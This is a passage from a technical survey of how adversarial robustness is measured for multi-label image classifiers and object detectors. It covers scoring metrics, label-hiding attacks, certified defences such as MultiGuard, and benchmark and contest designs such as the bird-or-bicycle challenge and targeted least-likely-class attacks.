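A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. It passes each logit through a sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-f(x)_c})$, which gives that class a probability of its own. Softmax probabilities have to add up to one, but sigmoid probabilities don't, so "mouse" and "keyboard" can both get 95%. The classifier returns every class whose logit reaches a threshold τ:

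$$\hat{L}_\tau(x) = \{\, c : f(x)_c \ge \tau \,\}$$

A common threshold is a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of 0. With the invented desk logits, that threshold would include even the toaster, which scores 1.0, so the table uses a logit of 5.0 instead. Precision is the share of returned classes that are correct, and recall is the share of correct classes that are returned. For these counts, the six visible classes in the example are the full label set.

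| Output | Change in the returned classes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | Mouse, keyboard, desk, phone and sweatshirt returned | 5/5 | 5/6 |
| A | None | 5/5 | 5/6 |
| B | Gains the toaster | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| C | Loses the mouse, gains the T-shirt | 5/5 | 5/6 |

Output A is no longer a failure, since the order of the classes doesn't matter. Output B lowers the classifier's precision because it includes a toaster that isn't there. Output C gets the same score as the output for the unaltered photograph, even though the mouse is missing, because the T-shirt replaces it in the count.

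Exact match is the strictest measure. It counts an image as correct only if the returned classes are the label set, with nothing missing and nothing extra. Its robust version is

$$\text{exact-match robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : \hat{L}_\tau(x') = L(x_i) \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_i\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The desk photograph fails exact match before anyone attacks it, because the T-shirt's logit is 4.5, below the threshold of 5.0. The sweatshirt's logit is exactly 5.0, so almost any change could remove it from the predicted labels. With 1,000 classes, a classifier that got each decision right 99.9% of the time, independently, would match the full label set on 37% of images. An extra correct label gives the attacker one more object to remove under exact match, whereas it never helps the attacker under any-label scoring.

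### Measures that give partial credit

Precision and recall can also be computed for a list of fixed length, the k highest-scoring classes $T_k(x)$:

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{|L(x) \cap T_k(x)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall at } k = \frac{|L(x) \cap T_k(x)|}{|L(x)|}$$

For the unaltered desk photograph and k = 3, precision is 3/3 and recall is 3/6. At k = 10, precision can't exceed 6/10 because only six classes are correct. The F1 score balances precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean.

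Average precision needs neither a threshold nor a fixed k. For one class, the evaluator ranks all the test images by their score for that class, computes the precision at the rank of each image that shows the class, and averages those values. If two photographs show a keyboard and the network ranks them first and third, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes.

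Object detection is harder because the model must draw a box around each object as well as name it. A box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the annotated box enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes 100 pixels square are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. That is enough at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. Average precision then ranks boxes instead of images, and an object without a correct box contributes zero.

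mAP pools boxes from every image, so it doesn't score each photograph as a pass or a fail. Suppose a detector finds the only two keyboards in a test set and draws no other keyboard boxes, for an average precision of 1. If an attack adds one false keyboard box with a higher score than either, the precision at the two correct boxes falls to 1/2 and 2/3, and the average precision falls to 0.58, even if the false box is in a photograph that contains neither keyboard. An mAP of 30% under attack therefore doesn't mean that the detector withstood the attack on 30% of the images.

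### Hiding labels from a multi-label classifier

An attacker can try to remove every true label from the model's top-k list, hide just one, or plant false ones. Hu, Ke and colleagues report that TkML-AP, which attempts the first, succeeded at k = 10 on 98.3% of PASCAL VOC photographs and 100% of COCO ones. However, their formula for success is looser than that aim, requiring only that neither the list nor the set of true labels contains all of the other. If a photograph has four labels and k = 3, the attack succeeds when the list includes one class that isn't in the photograph, even if the other two are right.

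The targeted version of the attack must fill the whole top-k list with classes of the attacker's choice that are absent from the image. On COCO with k = 3, it succeeded every time when the chosen classes were the highest-scoring absent ones, and 91.4% of the time when they were the lowest-scoring. With k = 10, the rates were 99.8% and 73.1%. The networks had no adversarial training.

An attack that wrecks the whole list is easy to notice. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *When Measures are Unreliable*, set out to hide chosen labels while keeping the usual scores close to normal. Write $H$ for the labels to hide, $f_{[k]}$ for the k-th highest score, and $[a]_+$ for $a$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, the attack minimises

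$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 + \Big[\max_{s \in H} f_s(x') - f_{[k+1]}(x')\Big]_+ + \Big[f_{[k]}(x') - \min_{y \in L \setminus H} f_y(x')\Big]_+$$

The first term, weighted by α, keeps the change small. The second pushes the hidden labels below k-th place, and the third raises the other true labels into the top k to replace the hidden ones. Output C shows a success at k = 5, where the mouse leaves the list, the T-shirt enters it, and precision at 5 stays at 100%.

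Sun and colleagues tested this on COCO by hiding the label "person" and comparing the damage with that caused by TkML-AP, which they adapted to hide the same label. The table shows how much each measure fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| k | Precision at k, TkML-AP | Precision at k, Sun and colleagues | mAP at k, TkML-AP | mAP at k, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
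| 5 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The new attack removed "person" from the list every time. At k = 10, the list lost only 0.7 correct labels on average, because another true label sometimes took its place. With TkML-AP, the list lost 4.6.

mAP still falls, and the test favours the attack. Sun and colleagues used only photographs with enough other true labels to fill the top-k list, which at k = 10 means at least 11 of COCO's 80 classes in one picture. The published fractions for k = 10 are consistent with a sample of 82 photographs. When the attack had to hide two randomly chosen labels at k = 5, mAP fell by 0.26, compared with 0.66 for TkML-AP.

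Averaging can still conceal a targeted loss even without such a careful attack. If a model stops finding one of 80 equally weighted classes, its mAP falls by at most 1.25 points, or 0.1 points if there are 1,000 classes. The online shop that blocks photographs of revolvers therefore needs to measure recall for "revolver" alone, under an attack that tries to hide revolvers.

### Guaranteeing a number of labels

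Some defences use knowledge of which objects belong together to spot implausible lists of labels, but an attacker who knows the rules can respect them. Jia, Qu and Gong (2022), in *MultiGuard*, point to one such defence that its own designers broke in this way, and offer a proof instead. For an image with label set $L(x)$, MultiGuard finds a number $e$ such that

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le R} |L(x) \cap T_k(x + \delta)| \ge e$$

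At least $e$ of the true labels then stay in the list of k under any change of L2 size up to $R$.

Like the top-k certificate that Jia, Cao and colleagues published in 2019, MultiGuard combines predictions on noisy copies of the image. The classifier now predicts several classes for each copy, and a class's share is the proportion of copies for which it is predicted. MultiGuard returns the k classes with the largest shares. To leave fewer than $e$ true labels in the list, an attacker has to raise the shares of $k - e + 1$ absent classes above that of the $e$-th ranked true label. If this is impossible even with the worst-case shares, the list is guaranteed to contain at least $e$ true labels.

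Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a ball and a bench, with shares of 90%, 70% and 40%, and the three leading absent classes have 15%, 10% and 5%. Let k = 3, the noise level σ = 0.5 and $R$ = 0.25. Under the 2019 certificate's bound on shifted votes, the objects' shares can fall to 78%, 51% and 23%, and the absent classes' shares can rise to 30%, 22% and 13%. We can't guarantee all three labels, because the top absent class, at 30%, might overtake the bench, at 23%. We can guarantee two, because the ball's 51% is above the second absent class's 22%. Certified precision and recall are therefore both 2/3.

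MultiGuard also bounds groups of labels jointly. An attacker may be able to remove either the dog or the ball from the predicted labels, but not both with the same change to the image, and separate bounds for each label would not account for this. Jia, Qu and Gong sampled 500 images each from VOC 2007, COCO and NUS-WIDE, a set of Flickr photographs labeled with 81 visual concepts. The table gives their results on VOC 2007 for k = 3 and $R$ = 0.5.

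| Method | Certified precision | Certified recall | Certified F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 certificate, applied to each label | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without joint bounds | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

All of the gain over the older method comes from the joint bounds. The precision of 31.3% amounts to 0.94 guaranteed labels per photograph. VOC photographs mostly have only one or two labels, which limits the precision that a list of three can reach. Hu, Ke and colleagues count an average of 1.43 in the 2012 edition, and at that average even a perfect list of three would have a precision of about 48%.

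The certificate for "two of three" labels doesn't establish which ones survive, so an attacker could still hide the one that matters most. The theorem works for any chosen set of labels, so the shop could certify "revolver" alone, but it would then lose the benefit of joint bounds on the true labels. The radius of 0.5 is also as small as it was in the 2019 results. This proof doesn't cover stickers, but *PatchDEMUX* (2025) provides a certified defence against them for multi-label classifiers.

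### Detectors on video frames and under attack

Even natural changes make detectors perform worse. Shankar, Dave and colleagues tested three detectors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the collection of similar video frames on which classifiers also lost accuracy under the any-label rule. For each anchor frame, they used the neighbouring frame on which the detector's average precision was lowest. They then repeated the test for localisation alone, which requires the right box but not the right class.

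| Detector | Detection mAP, anchor | Worst frame | Loss | Localisation mAP, anchor | Worst frame | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 | 76.6 | 64.2 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 | 66.3 | 11.5 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 | 80.9 | 70.3 | 10.6 |

Ignoring the class barely reduces the loss for the two Faster R-CNN models. Besides mislabeling objects, the detectors also misplaced or missed boxes in frames that people judged to be nearly the same, so a benchmark that checks only class labels would miss much of the instability. The R-FCN figures come from a different subset of the videos and aren't directly comparable with the others.

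The broadest recent benchmark for detectors is DetecBench, from *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025). It covers 61 detectors and 4,087 evaluations, with COCO as the main dataset. Each detector gets two scores, its lowest mAP under 20 steps of PGD or a closely related attack and its lowest mAP under image corruptions such as blur and fog. Detectors have improved greatly on unaltered images over the years, but their robustness hasn't kept pace, and high mAP on those images only weakly predicts high mAP under attack. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) likewise found that recent detectors are vulnerable to corruptions, with mAP falling steadily as the corruptions become more severe.

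DetecBench uses general attacks that need no adaptation to each detector because it aims to compare detectors, not estimate their absolute robustness. Even the comparison may be skewed, because a general attack can work better against one design than another. DINO, a transformer-based detector, is among the few that DetecBench finds notably robust when built on a large network such as Swin-L. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) presents an attack on the attention mechanism inside transformer-based detectors. The attack reduced DINO with Swin-L to an mAP of 1.44 on COCO, compared with 7.3 under an earlier specialised attack. The perturbation budgets may differ from DetecBench's, but a score so close to zero casts doubt on DINO's apparent robustness.

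### One object per crop

Boxes also make it possible to test recognition of each object without asking a classifier to find anything. Volkov and colleagues cut out every box in ReImageNet, which gave 96,051 tight crops with an average area of 33% of the photograph. They scored models on these crops in three ways:

- "Largest" uses only the crop from the biggest box in each image.
- "Any" counts an image as correct if the model recognises at least one of its crops.
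- "All" treats every crop as a separate test image.

For a fourth test, "ExCrops", they expanded each box in all four directions as far as possible without touching another box. They left out boxes that already overlapped. The 38,628 remaining crops cover 82% of the photograph on average, and each contains exactly one annotated object.

| Model | Whole image | Largest | Any | All | ExCrops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
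| EVA-02 (supervised) | 91.43% | 80.64% | 92.16% | 57.95% | 77.81% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (supervised) | 90.53% | 79.49% | 90.74% | 59.12% | 77.28% |
| EfficientNetV2 (supervised) | 88.31% | 79.57% | 90.90% | 63.74% | 76.67% |
| DINOv3 (supervised comparison) | 87.75% | 78.46% | 89.75% | 55.44% | 74.41% |
| SigLIP2-g (image-text matching) | 89.00% | 82.21% | 92.96% | 71.41% | 78.87% |
| Gemma 4 (multimodal language model) | 75.41% | 69.76% | 81.69% | 59.68% | 65.78% |

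Scores are about 10 to 12 points higher under "Any" than under "Largest", so in roughly a tenth of images the models recognise a smaller object but not the biggest one. "All" comes closest to requiring every object, and under it EVA-02 falls from first place to below Gemma 4.

ExCrops restore single-label scoring because a crop with one annotated object has one right answer, unless the object has several valid names. If an attack changes the answer for a crop of the mouse to "computer keyboard", that answer is wrong because the keyboard isn't in the crop. Top-1 accuracy and standard attacks would work without modification. No published study appears to have attacked models on these crops.

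The supervised models score 11.6 to 13.6 points lower on ExCrops than on whole images, while the image-text models and Gemma 4 lose about 10. Volkov and colleagues attribute the larger losses on tight crops to the supervised models' training on full ImageNet photographs rather than small cut-out objects, whereas multimodal language models are trained on more varied data. Expanding the crops restores some of the surroundings, and the supervised models in the table gain 13 to 20 points over "All", compared with 7.5 for SigLIP2-g and 6.1 for Gemma 4. Some of this gain may come from leaving out overlapping boxes, which are probably harder.

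Loss of context doesn't account for the whole drop. In a whole image, a model may name any object, but in a crop it must name the one shown, which may be a T-shirt that ImageNet's labels omit. Supervised training does little to teach models to name such objects when something more distinctive is nearby.

The exclusions also limit what ExCrops can test, because they leave only 40% of the boxes and remove objects that lie on or inside others. In the desk photograph, the space bar is part of the keyboard, so neither can have its own crop, and the desk's box may well overlap the rest. Crowded scenes, where the choice of scoring rule matters most, contribute the fewest crops.

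### What a complete answer costs

A multi-label test can't use RobustBench's classifiers as they are, because at most one softmax probability can exceed 50% and no threshold makes the predictions for each class independent. Hu, Ke and colleagues replaced the softmax layer with a sigmoid one and retrained their networks. Retraining on ImageNet this way would require complete labels for the training images, but ReImageNet covers only the validation set. The scores would also apply to the retrained models rather than the ones on the leaderboard.

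Missing labels distort scores more here than under any-label scoring, where they matter only if the first answer names the unlabelled object. If a detector finds a distant passer-by's sock that ReImageNet's annotators didn't label, the benchmark counts this correct detection as a false positive. The scoring would also need a special rule for cases where ReImageNet draws one box around a group of objects, such as seven bottles, and the detector boxes each one separately.

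Box thresholds are also partly arbitrary. ReImageNet's boxes leave a moderate margin around each object. If an object is 100 pixels square and its annotated box is 110 pixels square, a predicted box that fits the object exactly has an overlap of 0.83 and would fail a threshold of 0.85. An attack that shifts a box by a few pixels can then count as a success even though the detector still finds the object and labels it correctly.

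A fall in mAP can come from misplaced boxes, missed objects or false detections, and the score alone doesn't show which. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks detectors for radar images, therefore also reports the share of targets missed and the number of false alarms per image. Its patch made the detector miss 41% of the targets and raise about one false alarm per image. The same mAP could result from an attack that hides a revolver from a filter or one that overwhelms the filter's human reviewers with false alarms.

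## Is it better to remove ambiguous images or to count only gross mistakes?

Scoring a model on every object requires complete labels and usually a retrained model. A benchmark can avoid both by keeping one label per image. It can then either leave out photographs that have several right answers, or keep them and count an attack as successful only if it causes a gross mistake, such as calling a dog an aeroplane.

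### Birds and bicycles

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with very strict selection. It has only two classes, "bird" and "bicycle", and at least three people check every picture. They first say whether it contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. Toys and drawings count at this stage, so a photograph of a bicycle with a cartoon bird on its bell fails. The judges then mark the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle. A picture is valid only if it meets these conditions:

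- Every judge is sure that one class is present and the other is absent.
- The object fills at least half the picture.
- The whole object is inside the frame, with nothing in front of it.
- The object is real, or at least a photorealistic rendering.

A valid picture has exactly one right answer. A dog beside the bicycle does no harm, because "dog" isn't one of the classes.

A model answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. An attacker wins by finding one valid picture that the model labels wrongly. A model that always abstained would never lose, so each model must answer at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures, with every answer correct. Half the prize money would go to the first model to survive 90 days of attacks.

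The contest sets no perturbation budget. The attacker may rotate a photograph, paint over it or take a new one, in which case no original image exists to supply the label. Without human judges, an attacker could paste a large bicycle over a bird and claim a success when the model classified the image as a bicycle. The judges' agreement therefore replaces the budget as the limit on what the attacker may do.

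Even with two classes, some of the rules were unclear. Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests* lists questions that users posted, including "What's the definition of occluded?" and "Which of the provided images are unambiguous?" The size rule is also unclear, because a complete bicycle can hardly fill half a picture unless the gaps between its tubes and spokes count, and the judges' instructions don't cover this.

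### What became of the contest

The organisers began with a warm-up that used fixed attacks. One, SPSA, searches for small colour changes by estimating gradients from the model's outputs. Another tries shifts and rotations, and a third moves along the border between the classes to find a small L2 change. The contest's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists these accuracies, all measured with the model answering 80% of the pictures.

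| Model | Clean pictures | Shifts and rotations | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100.0% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet trained on bird and bicycle pictures | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (December 2019) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The first row is good evidence that ambiguous labels aren't the main reason ordinary networks fail robustness tests. This network made no mistakes on the clean pictures it answered, but small changes to the pictures made it confuse birds with bicycles almost every time. A second object in the picture couldn't justify those answers.

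The perfect scores in the last row are weaker evidence, because the attacks were fixed in advance. Brown and colleagues showed this by building a sham defence that adds random noise to the picture and hides the model's confidence. It stopped both attacks that look for small pixel changes, but it didn't make the model any better at telling birds from bicycles. They intended the main contest to expose such tricks by letting attackers study each model's code and design new attacks.

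That contest appears never to have opened. In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were verifying the winning warm-up entry and preparing to launch, according to a copy of their notice in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. A user later asked whether the contest had been abandoned. As of December 2025, the project's entry on the website Good First Issue, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, still listed the last code change as 17 September 2020. Nobody seems to have tested publicly whether a model could last the full 90 days.

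### The 2021 ImageNet competition

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later competition that did run, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and human judges. The organizers chose 15 validation images per class, all of which the target models classified correctly, and divided these 15,000 images equally among three rounds. About a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions.

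In the first two rounds, a program scored the altered images:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times S_{\text{success}} \times S_{\text{naturalness}} \times S_{\text{similarity}}$$

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. The first is the share of images that the target model got wrong. The second compares the altered images as a group with the clean ones, and the third compares each altered image with its original. Without the third, a team could have submitted unrelated pictures already known to fool classifiers.

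In the final round, the organisers ran each team's method on 5,000 images that the teams hadn't seen. Five people compared each successful altered image with its original, voted on whether its meaning had stayed the same, and rated its quality on a five-point scale. An image whose meaning had changed scored zero, and any other scored its average quality rating divided by five. The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000.

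First-round success rates predicted the final order poorly. Among the top five teams, the one with the highest success rate (95.14%) finished fourth, and the one with the lowest (46.08%) finished second.

The human check doesn't solve the problem of the mouse and the keyboard. An attack still counted as a success whenever the model's answer differed from the one original label. The judges assessed the altered picture, but the rules didn't require them to check whether the model's new answer was correct. An attack that changed the answer from "computer mouse" to "computer keyboard" on the desk photograph and left the picture looking the same could earn full marks. Choosing images that the target models classified correctly doesn't exclude such photographs, because a model can label a crowded desk "computer mouse". Five people were already looking at each successful image, so asking them about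 the model's answer too would have exposed these cases.

### Milder ways to select images

ImageNet-A and ObjectNet select images without anything like the bird-or-bicycle rules, and neither method guarantees that an image has a single right answer. To collect difficult images, ImageNet-A keeps photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. It uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that confusing one with another is a serious mistake. Selecting a model's failures can favour photographs in which the model named a second object, unless someone removes them afterwards. ObjectNet aims for variety, so people photographed household objects in their own homes, with instructions about the background, the angle and the object's position. Volkov and colleagues estimate that both test sets also contain some label errors.

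ReImageNet's labels can be used to select unambiguous images. In 28,685 of the 50,000 validation images, the annotators found exactly one valid class, and it matches the original label. If a model changes its answer from that class to another, it has made a real mistake, as far as the annotators could tell. The table compares the accuracy that Volkov and colleagues report for four models on these images with their accuracy on all 48,114 images that have a valid class.

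| Model | 48,114 images, original labels | 28,685 images with one agreed label |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 96.91% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 93.79% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 94.23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 80.92% |

The selection raises scores by 5.6 to 8.4 points. It helps EVA-02 mainly by removing photographs whose original label is wrong, rather than by keeping only easy pictures. On the 15,279 images where the original label is one of several valid ones, EVA-02 predicts a valid object 96.68% of the time, almost the same as on the images with one agreed label.

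Removing ambiguous images requires no new attacks, unlike any-label scoring, because existing results remain valid for images with one agreed label. Anyone with a record of which of RobustBench's 5,000 images each model classified correctly under attack could drop the ambiguous ones and recalculate the average. About 2,870 images should remain, which would make the random error in each score about a third larger. Pairs of classes that mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", would still need special treatment, since an attack can change the prediction from one to the other without causing a mistake.

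Removing ambiguous images leaves a sample that doesn't represent the original set. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so this selection would remove those pictures. A larger share of wild animal pictures would remain. A model that classifies birds well but office scenes badly could then rise in the ranking without having improved.

ReImageNet also marks dominant objects, which people notice immediately. A benchmark could keep only images with one dominant object and require the model to name it. This would keep some crowded photographs, but the answer "computer keyboard" would again count as a mistake when the keyboard in view is less prominent than another object. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that dominance is a subjective judgement. They also cut out crops with one object each, which keeps more of the crowded scenes but changes the picture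 the model sees.

### What clean pictures leave untested

Paritosh (2021) argues in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* that test sets with too few ambiguous real-world examples can't reliably measure performance, and that the resulting blind spots are a large risk once a system is in use. For example, a seller trying to get a revolver past the online shop's image filter might put it half behind a mug, or photograph it from so far away that it fills a tenth of the picture. Under the bird-or-bicycle rules, the judges would reject a comparable picture of a bicycle as an invalid attack. So a model could win the contest and still miss the pictures a dishonest seller is most likely to use.

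Having only two classes also makes the task much easier. A model might tell birds from bicycles by looking for wheels, which would not help it tell a revolver from a holster. The attacker has only one wrong answer to aim for, instead of the 999 in ImageNet. The perfect warm-up scores are therefore weak evidence of how the same methods would do on ImageNet.

The 80% rule applies only to clean pictures, so a model can abstain on every attacked picture and still win. That is reasonable if a person can take over whenever the model abstains. But an attacker who can't cause a wrong answer can still make the model abstain, and a seller who submits thousands of altered photographs could overwhelm the shop's staff. The 80% threshold also excludes models that abstain too often on clean pictures. Leino and Fredrikson's certified networks abstained on more than half of the CIFAR-100 images, and a network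 with that rate on the contest's clean pictures wouldn't qualify.

Human review also limits the number of tests. The contest planned to accept ten attacks a day from each team, so a team would need 500 days to submit 5,000 images, the number RobustBench attacks for each model. The 2021 competition planned a larger review, with 5,000 images per finalist and five judges per image. Each finalist could therefore require 25,000 votes on meaning and as many ratings of quality.

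### Aiming at a distant class

The second approach keeps the crowded photographs and changes what counts as a mistake. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, noticed that untargeted attacks on ImageNet often had "uninteresting" results, such as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. They wanted mistakes like a dog labelled as an aeroplane. Their attack therefore aims at the class that the network considers least likely for the unaltered image:

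$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_{c}\, p(c \mid x)$$

It then repeats the step

$$x_{n+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{\, x_n + \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p(y_{LL} \mid x_n)\big) \big\}$$

This works like PGD, with Clip keeping the change within the budget, except that each step makes the chosen class more probable instead of making the original label less probable. The step size α is 1/255, and for a budget of 4/255, their rule gives five steps.

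Kurakin and colleagues tested the attack on all 50,000 validation images with Inception v3, an ordinary ImageNet network. The attack made the network misclassify most images, even with fairly small perturbations. But they measured top-1 and top-5 accuracy on the original labels, so an attack meant to turn a dog into an "aeroplane" counted as a success at top-1 even if the network only chose another breed of dog. To count only gross mistakes, a benchmark would have to count an attack as successful only when the network outputs the target class.

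In the linear version of the desk photograph, the usual budget of 4/255 is enough to make "keyboard" the top prediction, but not "toaster", which is the least likely of the listed classes. The image therefore fails under ordinary top-1 scoring but passes under the least-likely rule.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Carlini and Wagner, uses three ways to choose the target class for an attack. In the average case, they pick a wrong class at random. In the best case, they attack every wrong class and report the easiest one for the attacker, and in the worst case they report the hardest. Attacking every wrong class takes too long on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so they approximate the best and worst cases there with 100 random targets.

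A random target will rarely be another object in the photograph. For the real desk photograph, which has eight valid labels, the chance is 7 in 999. A random target is more likely to be a class similar to the correct one. ImageNet's canine branch has 130 classes, so a random target for a photograph of a Labrador is another canine about 13% of the time.

### Why targeted success rates look reassuring

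Let $R(x)$ be the set of wrong classes that an attacker can make the network output for image $x$ within the budget. Suppose the network classifies all $n$ unaltered images correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds on an image if $R(x)$ contains anything at all, while an attack on a random target succeeds only if that class happens to be in the set. With $C$ classes, the success rates of perfect attacks are

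$$\text{random target} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|R(x_i)|}{C-1}, \qquad \text{untargeted} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : R(x_i) \ne \varnothing \,\}$$

If an attacker can reach ten of the 999 wrong classes on every image, an untargeted attack always succeeds, while one aimed at a random class succeeds 1% of the time. A report of 99% robustness to random targets would be accurate, even though an attacker can fool the network on every image. The least-likely rule has the same weakness, since it tests only one class per image, usually one that is very hard to reach.

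Sampling 100 targets helps only partly. If an attack can reach only one wrong class, the sample includes that class about 10% of the time. If it can reach five, the sample includes at least one of them about 41% of the time. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to attacking every target and keeping the closest result. Their best case must therefore cover all the wrong classes to match what an untargeted attacker can do.

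A seller trying to get a revolver past the shop's software doesn't need it to be classified as an aeroplane, because any permitted product will do. Gross mistakes should therefore be tested with an untargeted attack restricted to a list of seriously wrong answers, which succeeds if it produces any of them. Using this attack instead of one that targets a single class may hardly matter for ordinary networks, since attacks can usually make them output even the least likely class. But it could determine most of the score for a robust network if attacks can reach only a few classes.

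### Merging similar classes

Another way to ignore small mistakes is to combine classes. If $g(c)$ is the broad group that contains class $c$, an attack succeeds only when

$$g(F(x')) \ne g(y)$$

Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet used in robustness research, merges many of the animal classes into nine groups, including dogs, cats and birds, and leaves out the other classes. Confusing two classes in the same group therefore doesn't count as a mistake. The merged classes are like affinity sets that don't overlap, except that only the model's first answer is scored.

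The way a benchmark merges classes into groups can change the result. Suppose a network gives three breeds of dog 20% each and "tennis ball" 30%. The result is "ball" if the benchmark converts only the top answer into a group, but "dog", with 60%, if it first adds the probabilities within each group. The attack has to match the method, because an attack that stops when the breed changes may miss a later change from dog to cat.

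Merging related classes works well for dog breeds. In Ozbulak and colleagues' study, most of the altered canine photographs were classified as another canine, and none of those changes would count as mistakes if all canines shared one class. Most of the altered photographs of electronic equipment were classified outside that branch of the class hierarchy, so grouping classes by kind of object would still count most of those changes as mistakes, including any where the new label names a different kind of object that is also visible in the image.

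A group called "computer equipment" could cover the mouse and the keyboard, but the photograph also shows the desk, the phone and the T-shirt, and a group wide enough for all of them would include most things in an office. With such a group, as with an affinity set, a change to "computer keyboard" would not count as a mistake even in a picture that shows only a mouse. Two labels are both correct when both objects are in the same photograph, and a fixed grouping of classes can't take that into account.

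Restricted ImageNet leaves out both the mouse and the keyboard, which avoids the ambiguity between them. It also resolves the picture of the dog and the tennis ball, since "ball" is no longer a possible answer. But a photograph of a dog and a cat still has two right answers. The benchmark also can't test how well a network recognises any manufactured object, or detect errors within a group, such as confusing two dog breeds, which would matter for an app that identifies breeds.

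For a general ImageNet benchmark, it is better to start by removing images with several valid labels, such as those that show both a mouse and a keyboard, because false answers on the remaining images still count as errors. Classes that mean the same thing can then be merged, so that a change from "laptop" to "notebook computer" no longer counts as an error, while a change from "mouse" to "keyboard" still does if the image has no keyboard.
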